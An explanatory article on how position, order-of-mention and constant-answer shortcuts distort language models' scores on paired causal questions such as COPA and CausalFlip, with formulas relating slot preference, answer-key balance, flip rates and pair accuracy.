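# Position and order heuristics in language models' answers to paired causal questions

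## Paired causal questions and three ways to answer them without reasoning

Paired causal questions are two questions about the same events or evidence whose correct answers are related in a known way, usually as opposites. Researchers use these pairs to test whether large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word) can tell a cause from its effect. But a model can answer based on the order in which events or answer options appear, and then its score does not accurately measure this ability.

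A man drops a hammer on his foot and breaks his toe. One question is "Did the dropped hammer cause the broken toe?" and the other is "Did the broken toe cause the dropped hammer?" The right answers are yes and no. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets one right and one wrong in this pair and in every other pair of this kind. Its item accuracy, the share of single questions it answers correctly, is therefore 50%, while its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly, is zero.

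### Causes and causal graphs

X is a cause of Y if stepping in to change X would change Y. A causal graph is a diagram of such relations, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, define the patterns that three variables can form:

- A confounder is a common cause of two other variables, as when a country's wealth raises both its chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates.
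- A chain runs from a cause through a middle variable, the mediator, to an effect: the hammer falls, the foot takes the blow, the toe breaks.
- A collider is a common effect of two variables, as a broken toe is of dropped hammers and kicked doorsteps.

Some newer benchmarks, such as *CausalFlip* (2026), build their question pairs directly on these three patterns.

Jin and colleagues follow the common assumption that a causal graph has no loops. If X causes Y, then Y does not cause X, so a pair that asks about both directions has one "yes" and one "no". If only a confounder links X and Y, both answers are "no", and a model that always answers "no" gets both right. Real systems can have loops. For example, melting ice leaves a darker surface, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, so "yes" is a fair answer in both directions. The writer of a pair has to decide which of these cases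 applies before scoring the answers.

### Three formats

The hammer questions form a reversed-direction pair, "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) used this format on a large scale in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*. They took 276 cause-and-effect claims from online arguments about climate change and had nine models, among them GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, write out the steps between cause and effect, which gave 83,688 links. They then asked each model about its own links in both directions. The models answered "yes" to most of the forward questions and around half of the reversed ones. Not all of the "yes" answers to reversed questions are errors. Allein and colleagues point out that the events were short phrases without context, and that some links hold in both directions. For example,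 harm to trees can lead to water pollution, and air pollution harms trees.

In the two-option choice, a model reads about one event and picks the more plausible cause or result from two alternatives. The best-known set is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), which has 1,000 questions. In one example from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the premise is "The man broke his toe" and the question asks for the cause. Alternative 1 is that he got a hole in his sock, and alternative 2 is that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The wrong alternative is meant to be tempting. According to *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024), it should be related to the premise in meaning or time but have no clear causal link to it. A COPA item is a single question and becomes a pair only when someone asks it again with the alternatives swapped.

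A direction question names two events and offers the possible directions as options. The prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) has four: (A) the first variable causes the second, (B) the second causes the first, (C) neither, and (D) do not know. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities the model assigns to three separate statements: X causes Y, Y causes X, and X and Y have no causal relation. Because the model sees no list of options, it cannot favor one for its position in the list, although each statement still has to name one event before the other.

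### Three shortcuts on one example

A model using the option-position heuristic chooses an answer by its slot or label in the list, regardless of the answer's content. With the order-of-mention heuristic, it treats the event named first in the passage or question as the cause. With the constant-answer habit, it gives the same answer, such as "yes", to both questions of a pair. The table applies each shortcut to the hammer and toe example. A dash means that the shortcut yields no answer in that format.

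| Question | Correct | Option position (always A) | Order of mention | Constant "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the dropped hammer cause the broken toe? | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Did the broken toe cause the dropped hammer? | no | – | yes | yes |
| Was the broken toe caused by the dropped hammer? | yes | – | no | yes |
| Was the dropped hammer caused by the broken toe? | no | – | no | yes |
| Events: hammer dropped, toe broken. (A) The hammer caused the toe; (B) the toe caused the hammer | A | A | A | – |
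| Same events in the same order, options swapped | B | A | B | – |
| Events: toe broken, hammer dropped. Options as at first | A | A | B | – |

In the first two rows, order of mention and constant "yes" give identical answers. A plain reversed-direction pair therefore exposes both shortcuts but cannot distinguish them. The passive wordings can, because a model that takes the first-named event as the cause switches to "no", while a model that always says "yes" does not. Allein and colleagues used these same four wordings. In the direction question, swapping the options catches a model that always picks A. It does not catch a model that relies on order of mention, because that model picks the hammer in either slot. Only changing the order in which the events are named reveals that error.

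The constant-answer habit doesn't apply to the last three rows because they don't contain yes-or-no questions. It can still appear as a fixed preference for "neither" where a prompt offers that option. In the COPA item, a model that always picks alternative 2 correctly chooses the hammer, but it would choose the sock if the two alternatives were swapped.

The constant-answer habit is common enough that Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, include "same response to all questions" among the errors they tracked in 28 models. It can also produce high scores that look like skill. When Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, showed a few worked examples to two older models, Luminous and OPT, their scores on a set of causal questions rose to 75% and 80%. But in some of these set-ups the models had begun to answer every question the same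 way, and always answering "yes" would score 75% on that set. In the dataset of Jin and colleagues, by contrast, only 18.57% of items state a valid causal conclusion, so a model that rejects every item is right more than 80% of the time. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that older language models such as BERT often did this, and that their F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the valid cases, was well under 5%.

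### Recalling a causal fact and inferring one

A model can also get both halves of a pair right without reasoning about the evidence if it has already read the answer. Jin and colleagues distinguish between answering causal questions from empirical knowledge, such as knowing that a hot stove burns, and answering them by pure causal reasoning, which applies formal rules and works whatever the variables are.

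Their dataset tests the second route. Suppose there are only three variables, A, B and C. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does A directly cause C? If C were a common cause of A and B, or the middle of a chain between them, A and B would correlate too. They do not, so A and B must each cause C directly, and the answer is yes. No encyclopaedia contains this fact about A and C. The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 scored close to chance on such problems. Further training on the dataset helped, but the gain did not carry over when the researchers changed the variable names or the phrasing.

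Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make nearly the same distinction. Their "level-1" reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the context, while "level-2" reasoning deduces causal knowledge that may be new. They do not treat retrieval as a fault, since it is fast and suits simple questions. But researchers cannot tell from a model's answer to a familiar question which kind of reasoning it used.

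The phrase "causal parrots" comes from Zečević and colleagues. In their example, a scientist can work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while a model can take the same conclusion from a Wikipedia article. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. Proving this would mean tracing the facts to their source in the training data and showing that they were the best answers in terms of that error, which they call "arguably infeasible". They could test whether models give the right causal answers at all.

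Results were mixed even in 2023. On 20 questions about chains of lettered variables ("If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"), GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50%, OPT 20% and GPT-4 100%. Zečević and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen an earlier version of these questions in training. But GPT-4, with a few worked examples, also answered every question correctly in a second set, part of which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", about which there were no causal facts to recall. Zečević and colleagues object that worked examples let a model copy the pattern of a solution without understanding it. This is a fair objection, but applying a pattern to new terms is already more than reciting a fact. The result weakens the claim that language models "cannot be causal" more than it weakens the narrower claim that a right answer to a familiar question is no evidence of inference.

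One way around the problem is to ask questions whose evidence contradicts what the model has read. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, compare causal structures that fit common sense, contradict it or make no sense. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used 80 items that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight open models gave the right yes/no answer on only 35% to 52.5% of the items. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, recovered the right answer on at least 96.9% for every model. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that follows from the evidence but fall back on common sense when they reply. If so, a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability.

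The accuracy figures fit that account less well than the probe results do. A model that always fell back on common sense would get nearly all of these items wrong, not about half. The correct answer was "yes" on 47.5% of the items, so always answering "yes" would score 47.5% and always answering "no" would score 52.5%. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat scored exactly 47.5%. Its answers may still have varied from item to item, but accuracy alone cannot show whether it was recalling facts or giving the same answer every time.

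### What COPA's balanced answer key prevents

An answer key lists each correct answer and its slot. In COPA's key, the correct alternative's slot is random, and Roemmele and Gordon describe the resulting order as balanced across the test set. Always choosing alternative 1 therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. If one slot held the correct alternative more often, a model that tended to choose that slot would score higher without any causal reasoning.

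Balancing the correct answers between the two positions does not stop a model from choosing by position. It also does not reveal when a model has done so, because each question appears in only one order. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without using position and picks alternative 1 for the rest will score about 80%, but the score does not show which correct answers came from position. Balancing also does not change the order of events. The premise always comes before the alternatives, so the effect comes first in every question about a cause, and the cause comes first in every question about a result.

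A balanced answer key does not prevent systems from using word association either. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) compared five early systems that relied largely on how often words from the premise and the alternatives occur near each other in large collections of text. The systems scored between 58.8% and 65.4%, against 99% for people. These scores are poor but above chance, even though counting neighbouring words involves no judgement about causes. *Balanced COPA* later added a mirrored counterpart to each of the 500 development questions.

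The wording of the prompt also matters. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 scored at best 78.2% on COPA with the paper's own prompts, while two earlier studies had reported 84.8% and 92.0%. Guessing would score 50% in all three cases.

COPA is now close to exhausted as a test. The best system scored almost 85% in 2019. In 2024, Roemmele and Gordon measured 97.6% for Llama 2 70B and wrote that the benchmark "will soon become outdated", and Chi and colleagues report 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. Llama 2 70B missed 12 of the 500 test questions. Choosing by position fails about half the time when correct answers are evenly split between the two positions, so the model can have chosen only about two dozen answers that way. These scores do not show whether it inferred the other answers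 or recalled them. The test questions are online, and Roemmele and Gordon say they cannot rule out that models saw them in training.

Chi and colleagues tried to prevent recall by using questions based on news articles from January to April 2024, after their models' training data ended. Claude 3 Opus's score fell to 75.8% on the easier set and 69.2% on the harder one. They take the drop as a sign that the models had relied on recall. But GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new questions, and for the harder set it also made up false cause-and-effect pairs as wrong options, so those questions differ from COPA's in difficulty as well as age.

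## How answering by position raises or lowers a score

A habit of choosing by position can push a score up or down, and for two-option questions a short formula gives the size of the shift. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and gets those right in any order. On the rest it picks the first option with probability f, regardless of content. In the answer key, the correct option comes first in a share g of the questions. A guess is right if the correct option is first and the model picks the first, which has probability gf, or if the correct option is second and the model picks the second, which has probability (1 − g)(1 − f). So

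accuracy = k + (1 − k)[gf + (1 − g)(1 − f)]

### One model, three answer keys

Suppose a model has learned the answers to 40% of the questions (k = 0.4) and picks the first option on 90% of the rest (f = 0.9).

| Correct option comes first in | Guesses that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of questions | 74% | 40% + 60% × 74% = 84.4% |
| 50% of questions | 50% | 40% + 60% × 50% = 70% |
| 20% of questions | 26% | 40% + 60% × 26% = 55.6% |

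The model's knowledge covers the same 40% each time, but its scores differ by almost 29 points. The bracket in the formula also equals ½ + 2(g − ½)(f − ½), so the shift depends on how far the key favours one slot multiplied by how far the model does. If either favours neither slot, the shift is zero. The score rises if both favour the same slot and falls if they favour opposite slots.

The shift also shrinks as knowledge grows. With k = 0.9 and the 80% key, the same habit adds 2.4 points instead of 14.4. This fits with *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the US law school admission test, which found that shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers.

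An unbalanced key can also change how models rank, because different models favor different positions. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and LLaMA models it tested picked the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, tended to pick the third. In the two-option example with g = 0.8, a model that picks the first option on only 10% of its guesses would score 55.6%, compared with 84.4% for the other model, although both answer 40% of the questions correctly without guessing.

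An answer key is most unbalanced when every correct answer is in the same position. In the source file of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correct answer is always option 1, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept that order when it showed the questions to people. They chose option 1 on 38.2% of these questions, against 20.9% on other datasets with shuffled options, and the paper treats the difference as a sign of position bias. But because option 1 was always correct, 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, so it can't show whether they had noticed the pattern or knew some of the answers.

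When a question has more than two options, the expected score from guessing by position is found by multiplying how often the model picks each position by how often the correct answer is there, then adding the results. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this on a Ukrainian examination for judges by showing models the four options without the question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. It picked A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct on 29% of them, so its position preferences alone would give it a score of 28.7%.

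For 400 questions, Ovcharov then placed the correct option in each slot in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. If a model ignores content, its accuracy for each slot equals how often it picks that slot, so the four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%, however strong its preference. Sonnet's added up to 142.7%, so it was recognising some correct options by their wording as well as strongly preferring the last slot.

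### Asking every question in both orders

In the two-option version of this test, each question appears twice, with the options swapped the second time. The example model gets 94% right when the correct option is first and 46% when it is second. The two scores add up to 140%, and the 40% above 100% is the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing.

Pairing the two answers to each question gives more detail. If the model's two guesses on an unknown question are independent, the results are:

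| Outcome | How it comes about | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice | Knows the answer, or guesses the correct option in both orders | 40% + 60% × 0.9 × 0.1 = 45.4% |
| Wrong twice | Guesses the wrong option in both orders | 60% × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4% |
| Flip | Picks the same slot both times, and so a different option | 60% × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 49.2% |

A flip always contains one right answer and one wrong one. Mean accuracy is therefore the share right twice plus half the flips: 45.4% + 24.6% = 70%. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prove this identity for pairs of yes/no questions, and it holds for the same reason here: each pair adds 1, ½ or 0 to the average. Because the three shares sum to one, it follows that

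right twice − wrong twice = 2 × mean accuracy − 1

In the example, the share of questions answered right twice minus the share answered wrong twice is 45.4% − 5.4% = 40%, which is k. The guesses cancel out because a guessing model is as likely to be right twice as wrong twice. The two guesses need not be independent. For example, a model that picks an option at random for each unknown question and keeps it in both orders never flips. It is right twice on 70% of the questions and wrong twice on 30%, so the difference is still 40%.

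Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the correction of subtracting wrong answers from right ones to a 1920 article by McCall on school examinations. Psychologists still use the equivalent formula, twice the proportion correct minus one, in two-choice experiments such as those in *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory*. For a model with a slot preference, the correction works only if the answer key is balanced between the slots. Applied to the single-order scores of 84.4% and 55.6%, it would estimate the model's knowledge at 68.8% and 11.2%.

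### Why a balanced key leaves the flips in place

Setting g to ½ removes the average gain or loss from position for any value of f. But the flip rate in the example, (1 − k)[f² + (1 − f)²], does not depend on g. With k at 0.4 and a balanced key, a model scores 70% on a benchmark that shows each question in one order, whether it guesses evenly between the slots, picks the first on 90% of its guesses or always picks the first. The corresponding flip rates are 30%, 49.2% and 60%.

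An answer key that is balanced overall may also be unbalanced within a topic, and the formula applies to each topic score separately. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) gives the distribution for MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. Across the whole set, the shares of correct answers in the first to last slots are 22.9%, 24.7%, 25.5% and 26.9%. In the social science questions they are 21.7%, 23.4%, 23.8% and 31.1%, so always picking the last option scores 9.4 points more than always picking the first.

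Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive a formula for accuracy when the correct option is in a given slot, without assuming anything about what a model knows. This accuracy equals the share of questions the model gets right in every order, plus the flip rate times its accuracy on the flipping questions with the correct option in that slot. For the example model with the correct option first, this is 45.4% + 49.2% × 98.8%, or 94%. They tested 41 open-weight models, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2 families. On questions with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between a model's best and worst slots for the correct answer. They also split a common bias score into the flip rate and the positional skew.

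Researchers who study human perception have the same problem. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* notes that when people say which of two intervals contained a signal, their accuracy comes out too high in the interval they favour, even though they are equally sensitive in both. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, go further and argue that order effects make data pooled over both orders uninterpretable. That is too strong for a count of right answers, since the pooled 70% in the example is a correct average. But a reader who sees only the 70% would not guess that it averages 94% and 46%.

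### When a wrong answer is not a guess

The estimate of k assumes that the model has no firmly held false beliefs, so that every wrong answer is an unlucky guess. Suppose a model knows 50% of the answers, firmly believes the wrong option on 10% and guesses on the remaining 40%, again picking the first option nine times out of ten. It is right twice on 53.6% of the questions, wrong twice on 13.6%, and flips on 32.8%. Its mean accuracy is 70% and the difference between the first two shares is 40 percentage points, as before, but it knows half the answers. The subtraction gives the share known minus the share on which the model firmly believes the wrong option.

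In theory, the flips can be used to separate guesses from other answers. In this example, the model picks the first slot twice on 32.4% of the questions and the second slot twice on 0.4%. If the guesses are independent and the slot preference is the same on every question, the shares guessed right twice and guessed wrong twice both equal the square root of the product of these two figures, or 3.6%. Subtracting 3.6% from the 53.6% answered right twice and the 13.6% answered wrong twice leaves the 50% and 10% that were not guesses. In practice, the estimate is fragile because 0.4% of a 500-question test is only two questions.

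A model that relies on common sense even when the evidence contradicts it, as in Ding and Zhang's items, will be wrong in either order. Ok and colleagues count such questions separately as "stable-wrong" and warn that a low flip rate does not mean high accuracy.

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 189 models on 31,554 questions and found evidence that wrong answers are not just guesses. Estimates of ability based only on the models' wrong answers had a rank correlation of 0.943 with estimates based on all their answers. If models chose wrong options purely by position, those choices would probably not carry so much information about ability.

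Fei and colleagues' statistical model accounts for position by gradually giving a language model's slot preferences more weight as a question becomes harder relative to the language model's ability. This is more realistic than a sharp line between knowing and guessing. Examiners have made a similar objection to McCall's correction for a century. Kanzow and colleagues report that critics say it treats students as either knowing an answer fully or guessing blindly, when most have partial knowledge. The formula is still useful for showing how a slot preference affects a score, but k is at best a rough estimate of what a real model knows.

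### How far pair accuracy can differ from item accuracy

The same mean accuracy is compatible with a wide range of pair accuracies. If mean accuracy is a, pair accuracy lies between max(0, 2a − 1) and a. It cannot exceed a because a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right. Each failed pair contains at least one wrong answer, and there are 2(1 − a) wrong answers per pair on average, so at most that share of pairs can fail and pair accuracy is at least 2a − 1.

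If item accuracy is 75%, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. It is 50% if every wrong answer falls in a different pair, and 75% if the wrong answers come two to a pair. If item accuracy is 50%, which is chance, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Reporting accuracy separately for each version of the question can narrow the possible range of p, the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. Jiang and Zhai show that p is at most the smaller of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus one, or 0 if that is negative. The example model's accuracies are 94% and 46%, so its p must be between 40% and 46%. The mean of 70% alone would allow 40% to 70%. The actual figure is 45.4%.

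Comparing a model's accuracy on the two versions of a question helps much less when the accuracies are close. Jiang and Zhai gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person stood in front of another, then rephrased some of the statements without changing the answer. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the rephrased ones, not a statistically significant difference. But it answered 278 questions correctly only in the original version and 314 only in the rephrased version, so it got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs and both right in only 54.6%. GPT-4.1, on lists of 1,024 people, had a mean accuracy of 73.1% and got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs.

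Ok and colleagues give a similar limit for questions with K options shown in K rotated orders, so that each option appears once in every slot. The flip rate is at most K times the error rate. On ten-option questions, a model with 90% accuracy could therefore, in principle, change its answer on every question.

### Three strategies without causal knowledge

On reversed-direction pairs with one "yes" and one "no", strict pair scoring gives low scores to some strategies that use no causal reasoning, but not to others. The third row assumes that a passage describing the events precedes the questions and names the true cause first in 90% of cases.

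| Strategy | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each question | 50% | 25% |
| Take the first event in the passage as the cause | 90% | 90% |

A model that answers each question by flipping a fair coin gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the same baseline for tests that require two correct binary choices. When one correct answer is "yes" and the other is "no", a model that randomly answers "yes" 90% of the time gets both right in only 9% of pairs.

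The order-of-mention heuristic differs because it gives consistent answers when applied to the passage. If the passage mentions the hammer before the toe, the model answers "yes" to "Did the dropped hammer cause the broken toe?" and "no" to the reverse, and both answers are right. If the passage mentions the toe first, both answers flip and are wrong. Pair accuracy therefore equals item accuracy, which is its maximum. If 90% of passages mention the cause first, "right twice minus wrong twice" gives an estimate of 80% knowledge for a model that has none. Even if only half do, the heuristic gets 50% of pairs right, twice the coin-flipping baseline. *Back to Square One* (2021) warns more generally that scoring related questions as a group does not help when one shortcut solves the whole group. When applied to the question instead of the passage, the heuristic gets no pairs right, just like a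 constant "yes".

The 0% score for constant answers also depends on the two correct answers in a pair being opposite. In Jiang and Zhai's pairs, both versions have the same correct answer, which is "yes" as often as "no", so a model that always says "yes" gets half the pairs right. Agreement between the two answers is therefore weak evidence of skill. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers in 75.3% of pairs with eight people, but its agreement averaged zero across all list lengths after correcting for how often it said "yes".

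### Partial knowledge under strict pair scoring

Strict scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether the hammer caused the broken toe and 60% when asked the reverse. It answers "yes" to both questions and fails the pair, just like a model that gives "yes" 95% on both. But the first model clearly favours the right direction, and only its tendency to say "yes" hides this.

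Suppose a model favours the correct option by odds of 3 to 2 based on content alone, and a preference for the first slot doubles the odds of whichever option is there. The odds for the correct option become 3 to 1 when it comes first and 3 to 4 when it comes second, so the model picks the wrong option when the correct one is second. The know-or-guess formula treats this question as a pure guess, although the model had some evidence for the right answer.

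Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that strict scoring systematically underestimates models for this reason. They used Winoground, in which each group has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. The usual score requires each image to fit its own caption better than the other caption, and each caption to fit its own image better than the other image. They instead added up the fit scores for each of the two ways of matching images to captions, and counted a group as correct if the right matching had the higher total. GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

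Part of that rise comes from a higher chance level, since random scores pass the usual test one time in six and the matching test one time in two. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4.1's result rises from about 64% to 83%, which is smaller than the original gain but still large.

For a reversed-direction pair, the equivalent rule would assign "yes" to the question with the higher probability of "yes" and "no" to the other. The hammer example would then count as correct. But this rule builds in the information that exactly one answer is "yes", which is part of what the questions were meant to test. It would be wrong for two events linked only by a confounder, because both answers are then "no". It also hides the model's habit of giving both questions the same answer, and someone who asks a single causal question will still get the "yes".

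## Writing question pairs that expose answering by position

A question pair exposes a shortcut when the correct answer changes but the feature behind the shortcut stays the same. A model that relies only on that feature gives the same answer twice, so one answer is wrong. The main decision for the writer is therefore what to change between the questions. Each change that researchers have tried exposes some shortcuts but not others.

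### Reversing the direction

Causal discovery researchers try to work out which variables in a set cause which others, and many now ask a language model about one pair of variables at a time. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" and combined the answers as follows.

| Does X cause Y? | Does Y cause X? | Result |
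|---|---|---|
| yes | no | X causes Y |
| no | yes | Y causes X |
| no | no | neither causes the other |
| yes | yes | each causes the other |

They allowed the last result because some of their reference graphs, such as one of Arctic sea ice, contain two-way relations.

Answering "yes" every time or following the order of mention in the question puts every pair in the last row, and answering "no" every time puts every pair in the third. None of these habits produces a single direction, so none can be mistaken for knowing which event is the cause. Always answering "no" can still score well on a whole graph, because most pairs of variables in a large graph have no arrow between them. The car insurance graph that Feng and colleagues used has 27 variables, which make 351 pairs, but only 52 arrows, so answering "no" to everything is right for 85% of the pairs. To allow for this, they compared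 each model's errors with those of an imaginary model that draws the same number of arrows and gets every one wrong.

The rule for combining repeated answers can also bias the results. Feng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and recorded "yes" if at least five were "yes". Because ties count as "yes", a model that answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would be recorded as "yes" on 62% of questions. Its paired answers would then indicate a two-way relation for 39% of pairs and no relation for 14%, when both figures should be 25%. An odd number of samples prevents ties and so avoids this bias.

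If an introductory sentence names the two events in the same order each time, a model can still answer by position when the question is reversed. Feng and colleagues begin their worked examples with such a sentence and keep it unchanged when they reverse the question. In one example, the sentence names rain before carrying an umbrella, so a model that takes the first event as the cause gets both answers right, as it does with a passage that names the cause first. Their other example names eating before hunger, although hunger is the cause, so the two examples together do not teach this shortcut. Test writers can leave the sentence out or name the cause first in half of the pairs.

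The answer key must also specify whether indirect causes count. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of smoking, which leads to respiratory disease by damaging the lungs. An expert asked only about smoking and respiratory disease will rightly say that smoking causes the disease. But a graph that includes lung damage has no direct arrow between the two. If only direct arrows count, the expert's "yes" is an error, and a model with the same knowledge will seem to have a habit of saying "yes".

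### Changing the premise or the question type

In the two-option format, a writer can keep both alternatives and change the premise so that the other alternative becomes correct. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) built Balanced COPA this way in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. For the original premise "The man broke his toe", the dropped hammer is a better answer than the hole in his sock. For the mirrored premise "The man hid his feet", the hole in his sock is the better answer. Each alternative in the dataset is therefore correct for one premise and incorrect for the other.

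Balanced COPA was meant to remove clues in the wording of the alternatives. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, picked the right alternative in the original questions 59.6% of the time without seeing the premise, when guessing would give 50%. When the word "a" appeared in only one alternative, for example, that alternative was correct 57.5% of the time. After training on the original questions, BERT scored 83.9% on test questions that a model could solve from the alternatives alone and 71.9% on the others. After training on Balanced COPA, it scored 74.7% on the first group and 74.4% on the second. Its overall score fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%, so it could learn much of the task without those clues.

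Mirrored pairs can also expose a model that answers by position. In the examples from Balanced COPA that *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reprints, the alternatives stay in the same order, so a model that always picks the first one gets exactly one question of each pair right. But a model that prefers the sentence about the sock for its wording gives the same answers. The tester has to swap the alternatives as well to distinguish the two models.

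The 2019 results don't show whether models favor the first or second alternative. BERT and RoBERTa scored the premise with each alternative separately and chose the higher-scoring one, so neither alternative came first. Within each combination, Kavumba and colleagues always put the supposed cause before the supposed effect. They used the mirrored questions for training and tested on COPA's original test questions, so they did not measure pair accuracy either.

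Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, kept the premise and both alternatives and changed only whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. For "The accident was my fault", the alternatives are "I felt guilty", which is an effect, and "I was absent-minded", which is a cause. A model that ignores the question type picks the same alternative both times and scores 50%. DeBERTa, a 2020 model, fell from 91.6% on COPA's test questions to 72.3% on these questions, and BERT fell from 69.5% to 51.5%.

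Training on Balanced COPA slightly lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on the new questions, to 69.8%. Han and Wang suggest that the models had learned to rely more on which alternative was closest in topic to the premise. Balanced COPA removed the word clues in the alternatives but not this shortcut, because a cause and an effect of the same event are both close to that event in topic.

### Changing the causal relation: CausalFlip

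*CausalFlip*, which Wang, Zhu and Li released in February 2026, pairs questions about the same three events but changes the causal relation. In one example, monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer is "no" when the question is whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and "yes" when it is whether the monsoon will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams.

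If every pair had this structure, a model could learn that one question form always gets "no" and the other always gets "yes". Half of the pairs therefore have the opposite structure, which reverses the answers. One of these pairs involves typing practice, typing speed and city budget week. Practice does increase speed during budget week, and budget week increases neither practice nor speed. The benchmark has three sets, one for each basic three-variable pattern.

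| Set | Question 1 | Question 2 | Base structure (answers no, yes) | Opposite structure (answers yes, no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Does X cause Y during Z? | Does Z cause both X and Y? | Z causes X and Y | X causes Y; Z causes neither |
| Chain | Does X directly cause Z, with Y as context? | Does X increase Y, which increases Z? | X causes Y, and Y causes Z | X causes Z, with no path through Y |
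| Collider | Does X cause Y, with Z as context? | Do X and Y each cause Z? | X and Y each cause Z | X causes Y; neither causes Z |

Each set also has two templates, a direct question and a statement that the model judges with "yes" or "no". The four combinations of structure and template have equal numbers of pairs, so neither the template nor the question form reveals the answer. Wang, Zhu and Li also replaced events that appeared too often in one category.

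The benchmark mainly tests training methods. One question of each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, with 1,000 test questions per set. A model that copies its answer to each test question from the most similar training question would score 0%.

Wang, Zhu and Li tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, without further training and after three kinds of training. The first used only questions and answers. The second added written reasoning before each answer, such as a statement that no causal path leads from X to Y. The third, which they call implicit causal reasoning, included the same reasoning but gradually stopped giving the model feedback on it, starting with the earliest words. The aim was for the model to carry out those steps internally.

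They then repeated the last two kinds of training with a fixed passage of irrelevant text in front of the reasoning. This noisy-prefix test checks whether the model still answers correctly when the text changes but the causal relations do not.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
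| Implicit reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Written reasoning, noisy prefix | 69.9% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Implicit reasoning, noisy prefix | 76.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

Training on reasoning clearly helped. Wang, Zhu and Li also conclude that answers-only training does badly because the model matches meanings instead of judging causes. The figures support this explanation less well, because a model that copied answers from the paired training questions would score far below 50%, but answers-only training left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The model seems to have learned little of any kind from the answers. A second model, IBM-PowerMoE-3B, stayed close to 50% before and after answers-only training.

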